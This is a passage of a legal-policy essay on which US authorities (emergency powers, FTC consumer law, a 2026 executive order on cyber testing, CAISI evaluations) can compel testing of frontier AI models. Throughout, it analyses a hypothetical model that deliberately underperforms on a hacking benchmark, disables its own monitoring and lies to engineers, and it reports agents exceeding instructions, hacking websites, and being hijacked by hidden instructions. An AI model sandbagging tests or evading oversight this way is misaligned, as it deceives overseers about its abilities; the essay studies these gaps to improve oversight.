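The exemption arguably includes model weights because they are a file of numbers, and it plainly covers files. But people cannot read weights, which only tell a computer what to do. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* makes this point about free speech, where it weakens the claim that weights are protected expression, and a similar argument could apply to the exemption. Outputs look much more like information, since most are text that somebody reads.

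An older case makes it harder to argue that outputs are exempt. In *United States v. Amirnazmi*, the defendant had supplied Iran, despite the embargo, with ChemPlan, a program that forecast demand for chemicals from variables the user selected. *Court Upholds Iranian Trade Sanctions* (2011) explains that a federal appeals court accepted a Treasury Department rule that the exemption does not cover material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and held that ChemPlan was not exempt. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the user asks for it, so it would probably not be exempt under this rule either. Weights do exist when a company sells them, but ChemPlan's code presumably also existed when it was supplied, and the program was still not exempt.

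The court upheld the Treasury's rule as a permissible reading of the statute, a deferential approach that the Supreme Court abandoned in *Loper Bright*. *Loper Bright* did not overturn older rulings that relied on that approach, but a court in another part of the country could interpret the exemption for itself and reach a different answer.

The question came up again in June 2026, when the software company Legion LegalTech sued over the Commerce Department's letter restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models. The department had relied on export-control law, but Legion said the letter also exceeded IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Legion argued that Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs are informational materials. The essay says this is at least arguable, which is partly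 why it calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis for the restrictions than export controls.

### What the tariff ruling means for testing

The U.S. Supreme Court's February 2026 decision that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs would probably not have weakened the legal basis for the cloud rule. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, found that each of the nine verbs defining the president's powers under the main provision describes a way of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce, and that none includes raising revenue. "Investigate" is one of the nine, and the Act separately authorizes reporting requirements. A duty to identify foreign customers and report what they are training is therefore close to what the Act's text authorizes.

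Compulsory evaluations before foreign sales are a harder case. The government could call them an ordinary way to "regulate" exports, and the Court expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. But no president had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA, and the six justices took that as strong evidence against the tariffs. A company challenging a testing program for AI models would surely point out that the program was new too. It could also quote a part of the opinion in which Roberts and only two other justices refused to exempt emergency laws from the major questions doctrine.

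None of these readings covers the Ohio company's internal model, because the company's own use of the model isn't foreign commerce. In May 2026, after the ruling, Ball and Frazier wrote that courts would probably reject IEEPA as a basis for making American companies submit their models to government review.

### The case for emergency powers, and its limits

IEEPA's main attraction is that a president can invoke it without a vote in Congress. Congress then needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. The powers are also broad enough to fill a gap in the export controls on advanced chips, since a foreign company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent them through the cloud. During an attack, a president might reasonably prefer using IEEPA to waiting for a bill.

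The cloud rule gained little from that speed. Three years passed between Trump's order and the proposed text, partly because the order required public comment. The ease of declaring an emergency also has a drawback. Roberts quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis.

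A different emergency law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, does not require a foreign connection. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, a president may close or take control of radio stations and of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* notes that this could arguably cover most computers and data centers, but no president has used the section and courts might well reject that reading. If courts accepted it, the government could shut down the Ohio company's servers. The section does not require anyone to test a model or report on one, so officials would need another source of information to decide whether to shut the servers down.

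## Consumer protection: what the Federal Trade Commission can ask about a model

The imagined company in Ohio fell outside the emergency economic powers because it was American. If it sold its model to American households, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against it under the Federal Trade Commission Act. This law doesn't require an emergency, a foreign customer or a minimum amount of computing power. To win a case, the FTC has to show that the company misled consumers, injured them or probably will injure them.

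### Two tests and a power to ask questions

Section 5 of the Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". As *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

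A company can meet all three without making any claim about its product.

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it matters to their decision. In August 2023, the FTC accused the company Automators of exaggerating what its AI tools could do, including its use of ChatGPT to write customer-service scripts. The case depended on what Automators had told its customers, so testing ChatGPT for dangerous abilities would not have helped decide it.

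Section 6(b) lets the FTC study an industry by requiring companies to answer questions, even if the information is confidential and nobody has accused them of anything. When the FTC suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. A company can comply with either kind of demand by handing over information it already has, without running a new test.

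### The 2025 orders on companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they measured, tested and monitored the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The Washington Times (2025) quoted two of the three commissioners on their reasons. Melissa Holyoak cited reports that employees might have warned their companies about doing too little to protect young users, and Mark Meador cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

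The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer under oath. Among many other things, the company had to describe:

- how it had trained, tested and red-teamed any model it had developed for the product;
- which harms it had looked for before releasing each version, what metrics and thresholds it had used, and the job title of whoever approved the release;
- how it had watched for harms after release;
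- which safeguards it had considered or tested, and why it had rejected any of them;
- what research it knew of that linked the product to harm, and what concerns its employees had raised.

This is far more detailed than the red-teaming reports in President Biden's 2023 order. The definitions are also broad. A companion product is any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. That describes most general-purpose chatbots. A "negative impact" is any actual or potential adverse effect connected with the product's outputs, use, design or software architecture.

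Read literally, the order therefore covered some tests for model deception. The FTC had asked how OpenAI tested the model behind ChatGPT, which would include any check for whether the model hides abilities from testers. A company could object that such checks had little to do with teenagers. In the order, the FTC invited companies to discuss a narrower search with its staff, who had little reason to insist on tests for hidden hacking skills in a study about children.

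Section 6(b) authorizes wide-ranging studies, so the focus on children was the Commission's choice. The list of recipients reflects that focus. It includes Snap and Instagram but not Anthropic, which makes sense for a study of teenagers and chatbots but would be odd for a study of dangerous capabilities.

The FTC appears to have published no findings from the study by early December 2026. Even a published report might not reveal which company skipped which test, because the FTC can publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. If the answers showed that a company had tested badly, the FTC would need another power, most obviously section 5, to require better testing.

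### The Rite Aid settlement

The FTC used section 5 in this way against the drugstore chain Rite Aid in December 2023. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The system produced thousands of false matches, some with people whose suspected offenses took place thousands of miles away. Employees who trusted the alerts followed innocent shoppers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police.

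The FTC charged that Rite Aid had not tested its facial recognition system's accuracy before using it, had not asked its suppliers whether they had tested it, and had not tracked the rate of false matches afterwards. The system was more likely to produce false matches in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. The Commission treated the failure to test as part of what made the practice unfair.

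Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it uses such a system after the ban, it must test accuracy before deployment and at least once a year. Zweifel-Keegan's *Biased AI systems face the music* lists what the company must then assess in writing, including the risk that wrong results cause physical, financial or reputational injury, stigma or severe emotional distress. The company must also check whether accuracy varies with characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

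All of this protects the people in the store. The complaint is about false matches, which can harm innocent customers. A system that missed every shoplifter would cost Rite Aid money without harming those customers. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* likewise describes the yearly assessment as an evaluation of the risks that false positives pose to consumers.

Within those limits, the settlement went further than the 2023 reporting order, because Rite Aid accepted a duty to run specified tests and a ban in the meantime. The duty binds only Rite Aid, but other companies can read the order as a guide to what the FTC expects. Zweifel-Keegan suggests that the order may come to be seen as the start of a "common law of AI governance".

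### State demands about delusional chatbots

State attorneys general, who enforce their own states' consumer laws, have asked for tests of how chatbots behave. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about child safety, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). In December, 42 attorneys general sent a second letter to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The companies had until January 16, 2026, to commit to changes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

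In the December letter, the state attorneys general (2025) objected to two kinds of output. "Delusional" outputs are false or likely to mislead the user, including those in which a chatbot presents itself as human. "Sycophantic" outputs come from a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by flattering users or validating their doubts. The attorneys general linked such outputs to several deaths and to hospitalizations for psychosis.

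Its sixteen demands included safety tests for both kinds of output before release, publication of the results, and recalls of products that companies could not fix. Companies would also have to submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, and let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without company approval. This would give outsiders direct access to the models, which neither the 2023 reporting order nor the companion-chatbot orders did.

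A test for sycophancy is a behavior test, and it comes close to the problem of model deception. Many developers train models by having people rate answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. The attorneys general point out that a model may learn to exploit quirks in its human evaluators instead of giving better answers. Such a model gives its developer a false picture of its quality, even if nothing in it resembles an intention to mislead. But the attorneys general were concerned about the effect on users, and a model could pass every sycophancy test while still hiding its skill at hacking.

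The letter could not compel any of these tests. The attorneys general wrote that the companies "should" make the changes and that failing to do so might violate state laws on defective products, warnings, unfair or deceptive practices and children's privacy. To enforce those laws, they would have to sue. On October 14, 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). Because the claim is consumer deception, the main issue is likely to be how what OpenAI told the public compares with what it knew or should have known.

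### When a hidden ability deceives a customer

Unlike some newer state laws on frontier AI, the FTC Act has no term for deception by a model. If a model misleads its developer, whether the developer has also deceived consumers depends on what the developer tells its customers.

The hypothetical model hid its hacking skill from its developer by scoring 9 out of 40 instead of 31. If the developer sells the model without making any claim about safety, it has told customers nothing false, and the FTC would struggle to call the sale deceptive.

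Suppose the company's website describes the model as "tested and safe" and unable to carry out serious attacks. A customer reads this and gives the model access to her home computer. The claim is false, it mattered to her decision, and a reasonable person would have believed it. The company believed it too, but the deception test does not depend on what the company believed. The FTC could therefore act against a developer whose own model had misled it, and would have good reason to ask whether anyone had checked the score of 9.

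The company could easily end the dispute by deleting the sentence from its website. Later customers would no longer see the false claim, but they would still get the same model with its hidden ability.

An omission can also be deceptive. If the company discovers the gap between 9 and 31 and keeps selling the model without telling customers, the FTC could argue that the omission misleads them. A company that never makes the comparison has less to disclose, which gives it some reason not to look. The unfairness test works against this incentive, at least as the FTC applied it to Rite Aid, where one of the charges was that the company had not asked about accuracy.

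### The data-security precedent

Over many years, the FTC extended section 5 to data security by bringing cases against companies that stored customers' data carelessly. It argued that the section's ban on unfair practices required reasonable security measures. Most of the companies settled and agreed to adopt specified practices and accept outside audits. In several cases the FTC also made them delete models built with illegally collected data. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* suggests that the same strategy could work against AI developers that release models without following accepted safety practices.

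Several points support the argument. The FTC can act on likely harm without waiting for the harm to occur. It can also pursue a company that gives others the "means and instrumentalities" for deceiving people, which might cover a developer if criminals foreseeably use its model for fraud. And if criminals use a model to steal someone's bank details, the victim could not reasonably have avoided the injury, since she may never have heard of the model.

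Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya gave the idea some support in his statement on Rite Aid. DLA Piper (2024) quotes his view that section 5 requires companies to take reasonable measures against foreseeable harms when they automate "important decisions about people's lives". This duty would cover software that screens job applicants. It applies less clearly to a general-purpose model that writes code, since the code may do great damage without making decisions about people.

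What counts as reasonable is also harder to judge for model deception than for data security. A company accused of poor data security could compare itself with a large body of common practice. Tests for model deception are newer, and a developer could truthfully say that experts disagree about which ones work. That defense would be strongest for subtle deception. It would be weak for the invented company, because it could have found the gap in its scores by giving the model the same forty tasks under two descriptions.

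Most of the data-security cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to rule on the FTC's theory. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would also decide independently whether "unfair" covers inadequate testing of a frontier model. A developer that can afford to litigate might well prefer a trial to a settlement with twenty pages of obligations.

The FTC also enforces section 5 case by case, which is slow. It sued Rite Aid about three years after the conduct in its complaint had ended, and a frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period. A settlement can cover future models, but only those of the company that signed it. *Existing authorities* accepts this point and describes section 5 as a stopgap until there is a proper licensing law.

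The objection that section 5 is poorly suited to weapons risks seems harder to answer. Suppose a model gives a malicious chemist a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is a thousand lives, which any sensible regulator would take seriously. But the statute requires that a practice cause, or be "likely" to cause, injury to consumers. One in a thousand is not likely in the ordinary sense, and the people killed in the attack need not have bought anything connected to it. A court might read both "likely" and "consumers" more broadly, but the FTC has traditionally not dealt with weapons and would have to persuade the court that it knew how to judge the risk.

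Loss of control fits the FTC's authority less easily than fraud but more easily than weapons. When a model deletes a customer's files after she tells it to stop, her injury looks like any other from a faulty product. But if a model escapes its developer's oversight without harming anyone, the FTC has to show that the escape is likely to harm consumers.

### The FTC's 2026 investigation

In July 2024, *Existing authorities* found little sign that the FTC wanted broader responsibilities for AI safety. But on September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). By then, AI companies had disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond human instructions, reached the internet and hacked outside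 websites (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The FTC's confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

Two weeks later the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to third-party AI organizations and to make top executives testify. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who also co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems.

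Together, these documents fit both halves of section 5. FTC lawyers can compare the marketing materials with the incident records to check whether a company advertised controls that it knew had failed. The records of safeguards would help them argue that a company had been careless. Those records may well include tests for loss of control and model deception, since a developer that investigates why an agent broke out of a test environment has to examine how the agent behaved. The FTC could therefore see evidence on these hazards that it had little reason to seek in its chatbot study.

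The investigation also concerns unreleased models. Consumer law can apply to these too, since data-security law already covers what happens on a company's own servers when it affects the public. If an internal model breaks into an online shop and exposes its customers' addresses, those customers suffer an injury they could not have avoided, even though the developer never sold them anything.

The Ohio company's model, in its original form, is still a difficult case for the FTC. It switches off its own records and lies to the engineers who use it, but no consumer has yet been injured and no customer has seen an advertisement for it. The FTC would have to show that such a model is likely to harm people outside the company. Before 2026, it would have had to rely mostly on laboratory experiments, but now it can also cite real websites that AI agents hacked.

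## National-security review: the 2026 order on testing for cyber capabilities

The Federal Trade Commission would have to show likely harm to consumers before acting against the Ohio company, while government testers would need only the company's consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary program for developers to give officials early access to models that are very good at hacking.

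*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as published in the Federal Register, cites no statute as the basis for this testing. Trump relied in general terms on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". He also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that declines testing does not violate the order.

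President Biden needed the Defense Production Act in 2023 because he was ordering companies to report. A voluntary program doesn't need that authority and doesn't have to be limited to the harms covered by one statute. President Trump could have invited developers to submit their models for tests of anything, including model deception, but the only abilities he mentioned in the 2026 order's testing section were cyber capabilities.

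### How a model qualifies for review

Most of the order is about defending computer networks. Trump told agencies to strengthen their own systems, for example, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. In section 3, which deals with testing, he gave officials 60 days to:

1. build a classified benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models;
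2. set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision for the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, after consulting other officials;
3. design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to covered models, and help choose "trusted partners" that get them early.

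The access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, such as a power company that wants to find its own weak spots before attackers do. News reports often describe this, slightly inaccurately, as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

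With access, officials can choose the tests themselves, which Biden's reporting duty did not let them do.

Whether the order covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 40 hacking tasks and the order covers models that solve at least 20. A model that solves only five would not be covered, even if it routinely lies to its developer's engineers or would be very useful to someone building a biological weapon.

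A model that is skilled at hacking can also stay below the threshold through deception. The hypothetical model that can solve 31 tasks, but solves only 9 when it expects a high score to delay its release, would fall below it. The order's wording would let the NSA check for such deception, since a benchmark that a model can fail on purpose does not assess its capabilities well.

The cyber threshold limits which models officials receive, but the order does not limit what they may test those models for. In 30 days, NSA staff could also examine whether a covered model misleads its operators, unless the access agreement ruled that out. The threshold may even select some of the right models for this, because a model that can break into a corporate network is better equipped to escape its developer's controls. But hacking skill does not show whether a model is inclined to escape, and a model can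 give its engineers false research results without hacking anything.

The order only partly covers internal deployment. A developer may ask about a model still "under development", which could be one that only its own staff use. However, the access period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so if the Ohio company intends to keep its model for its own engineers, there is no date to count from.

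### How an agency's mission selects the hazard

Because no statute defines the harm, what gets evaluated depends heavily on who does the testing. Section 3 gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department, acting through its standards agency NIST, has only a consulting role. The section does not name the Energy Department, which has expertise in nuclear weapons, or the health agencies, which have expertise in dangerous pathogens, though officials may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

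The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. An agency that takes on new work without new money will probably choose the version closest to what it already does. The NSA already employs many people who know how to break into networks, so it can test a model's hacking ability much more readily than its honesty.

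Cybersecurity agencies got the job of testing models partly because of earlier fears about hacking. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic initially withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then held meetings with industry about the risks, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials also considered having the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The cybersecurity agencies may well keep testing mainly for cyberattacks even if some other danger becomes more urgent.

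An October 2024 presidential memorandum assigned the same kind of voluntary testing differently, dividing hazards among several agencies according to their expertise. The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was to lead unclassified tests, and other agencies were to add classified ones.

| Hazard | Testing section of the October 2024 memorandum | Section 3 of the June 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
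| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute; NSA for classified tests | Classified benchmark, with a threshold set by the NSA director |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute; Energy and Homeland Security to help plan classified tests | Not listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Not listed |
| AI systems acting autonomously | AI Safety Institute | Not listed |
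| Model deception | Not listed | Not listed |

Under the 2024 assignments, the institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and automate the development of other dangerous models. The Energy Department was to complete a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and, where appropriate, test modified versions that might perform better.

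The 2024 tests also depended on "private sector cooperation", so Biden had no more power to compel them than Trump had in 2026. Biden's list of hazards to test was still much longer, which shows that the law did not force Trump to limit the benchmark to hacking.

Secrecy law affects who can run some of the tests. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is accurate, an evaluator may have to compare it with design information that the Atomic Energy Act restricts. The Energy Department can do this in its own facilities, but an unclassified laboratory at NIST cannot. This is a good reason to assign nuclear testing to the Energy Department, but it doesn't justify omitting those tests.

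Dividing hazards among agencies by expertise works less well for model deception. The government has had nuclear weapons specialists since the 1940s, but it had no department for detecting AI models that deceive their developers. The closest equivalent in 2024 was the AI Safety Institute, which could add "other risks" to its tests. Its mandate was AI itself, while the other agencies each dealt with a particular kind of weapon or attack.

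### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after their release. They did not provide for public transparency about the results, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

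On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other hazards, but the list omits autonomous behavior, which the 2024 memorandum had included alongside these three.

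"Demonstrable" is harder to interpret. After the hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, CAISI could reasonably call loss of control a demonstrable risk under Lutnick's existing statement.

The statement mentions hidden misbehavior only in foreign systems. CAISI is to look for vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets someone who knows about it control or bypass a system. If a Chinese model behaved well in tests and then sabotaged its users' code, CAISI would have a clear instruction to investigate. To test an American model that did the same, CAISI would have to rely on the broader language about national-security risks.

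Observers disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was right that voluntary testing would survive, and it later grew, but Carvao's reading fits the shorter list of hazards better.

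On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS.

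Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with weakened safeguards or none. This helps evaluators see what the model can do, since a refusal to write attack code would otherwise hide the ability to write it. Using only such a version for behavior tests would be a mistake, because removing the safeguards may also change how the model behaves, and the developer's own engineers may be working with a different version.

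### What CAISI's published evaluations measured

CAISI's published evaluations from September 2025 to July 2026 include reports on several Chinese models. They mainly cover capability and how well the models resist misuse.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The hacking benchmark drew on 285 difficult security challenges, of which the model solved an estimated 32%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months, so the estimate can depend on who picks the tests.

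To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing, in which students' answers reveal both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. The probability *p* that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times higher.

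The formula has no term for effort, so a model's estimated ability falls by the same amount whether it fails a task deliberately or because it lacks the ability. The method is sensible for comparing models that are trying to succeed, but CAISI would need a separate test to establish that a model is trying.

CAISI's September 2025 study of three DeepSeek models covered security, cost, adoption and how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get around safeguards, the most secure of the three answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In July 2026, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reported that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, allowed it to help develop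 working cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on American models did.

CAISI came closest to testing for loss of control in its work on agent hijacking. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent that reads it follow them instead of its user's request. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. These tests measured whether an attacker could make an agent disregard its user, so a model that does so without an attacker's involvement could still pass.

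None of these findings concerns whether a model deceives its developer or tries to avoid oversight, but CAISI could have tested every leading American model for either behavior without publishing the results. Its public reports are an unrepresentative sample of its more than 40 evaluations, because the AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

In June 2026, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the new order. Some officials reportedly felt the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on July 17, so the pause either had ended by then or did not apply to every report.

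### Whether the president could have required the tests

Four weeks before Trump signed the order, Ball and Frazier argued that he lacked the authority to make vetting compulsory. They quickly dismissed the emergency economic powers and the Communications Act and gave more attention to the Defense Production Act. In their view, the information powers in Title VII exist to help the government administer the act, for instance by finding weak points in military supply chains, and a president would struggle to connect the compulsory handover of a commercial model to a specific defense effort.

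This seems right for a general vetting requirement. It is less persuasive for a model the military already uses, because a defect in that model is plainly a defense-supply problem. But a program limited to such models would miss many others, and the administration wanted to detect dangerous hacking abilities in any model that had them.

Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary alternative in which CAISI would test models two or three weeks before general release. If it found a serious cyber threat, it would warn CISA, which could declare a significant incident and use an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect their networks. Developers would have reason to cooperate, because a company that skipped the test could be blamed if a wave of attacks followed, and volunteering might help avoid a mandatory system.

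Trump's order kept testing voluntary, as Ball and Frazier had proposed, but did not give CAISI the role they wanted. They wanted CAISI to use publicly disclosed evaluations. The order relies on a classified benchmark and gives the main decision to the NSA. Their plan, like the order, is mostly about cyberattacks, partly because the emergency fund is too. CISA can pay to help a water utility fix its software, but the fund offers no obvious help to engineers who discover that their model has been giving them deceptive answers. The laws governing the response can therefore influence which test results are useful, even when no statute limits the tests.

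The need for a developer's consent also affects what gets tested. A developer might agree to a month of hacking tests but refuse an open-ended study of how its model behaves, especially if the results could embarrass it. Officials who cannot compel access may have to accept only the hacking tests. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

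Developers may find it difficult in practice to refuse the voluntary terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that these terms could become a standard that companies feel pressure to meet. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, which gave other developers another reason to cooperate.

### From safety to security

The Congressional Research Service describes an "apparent shift" from AI safety under Biden's 2023 order to AI security under Trump's. It gives building human values into AI systems as an example of safety, and protecting those systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. On these definitions, a model that switches off its own monitoring software is a safety problem because there was no outside attack.

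Trump's 2026 order is a real shift from Biden's 2023 order, although the 2023 order also left deception out of its interim list of test results. Biden's order named deception in its definition of a dangerous model, so officials could have cited that definition when they wrote more detailed requirements. Trump's order has no comparable language.

Trump came closer to the subject three days later in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is about the government's own use of AI. The memorandum tells national-security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. An agency cannot sensibly call a system controllable without checking how it behaves when given a choice, so this language could support tests for deception and loss of control. But the standard applies only to systems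 the agencies adopt, so it does not cover developers that do not sell to them or models that a developer keeps for its own research.

### One agency as author and examiner

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

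This would probably improve the cyber tests. An assessor might notice that a model solves far more tasks when they look like ordinary work. But the centers would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A second opinion on a hacking score also would not add biology or deception to the benchmark. Adding them would require a change in what the government asks the assessors to measure.

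Ropes & Gray points out that classification may keep a company from knowing in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment process usual for federal standards.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, but an official who confirmed this would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that staff went over the framework on August 4 with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

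Only participating companies were to receive the details of the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said the document was expected to set terms for government access, including confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection of intellectual property. These terms come directly from the order and reveal little about the tests. An article excerpted on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, said the leaked details did not seem to address many core AI safety concerns. This is weak evidence because few people have seen the document, but it fits the order's focus on hacking.

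In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the preview, although Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended. The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the system de facto licensing and listed which models it covers as still unknown.

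The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and the framework had apparently not been published by early December.

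There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, because publishing difficult hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. The case for keeping the whole framework secret is weaker, since the White House could disclose which hazards the testers examine, and whether they check for deliberate underperformance, without revealing any tasks. For now, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA would notice a model that can solve 31 tasks but deliberately solves only 9.

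## Export controls: the June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Ten days after President Trump set up the voluntary program in Order 14409, his administration used a compulsory power against a developer. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

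### How export controls work

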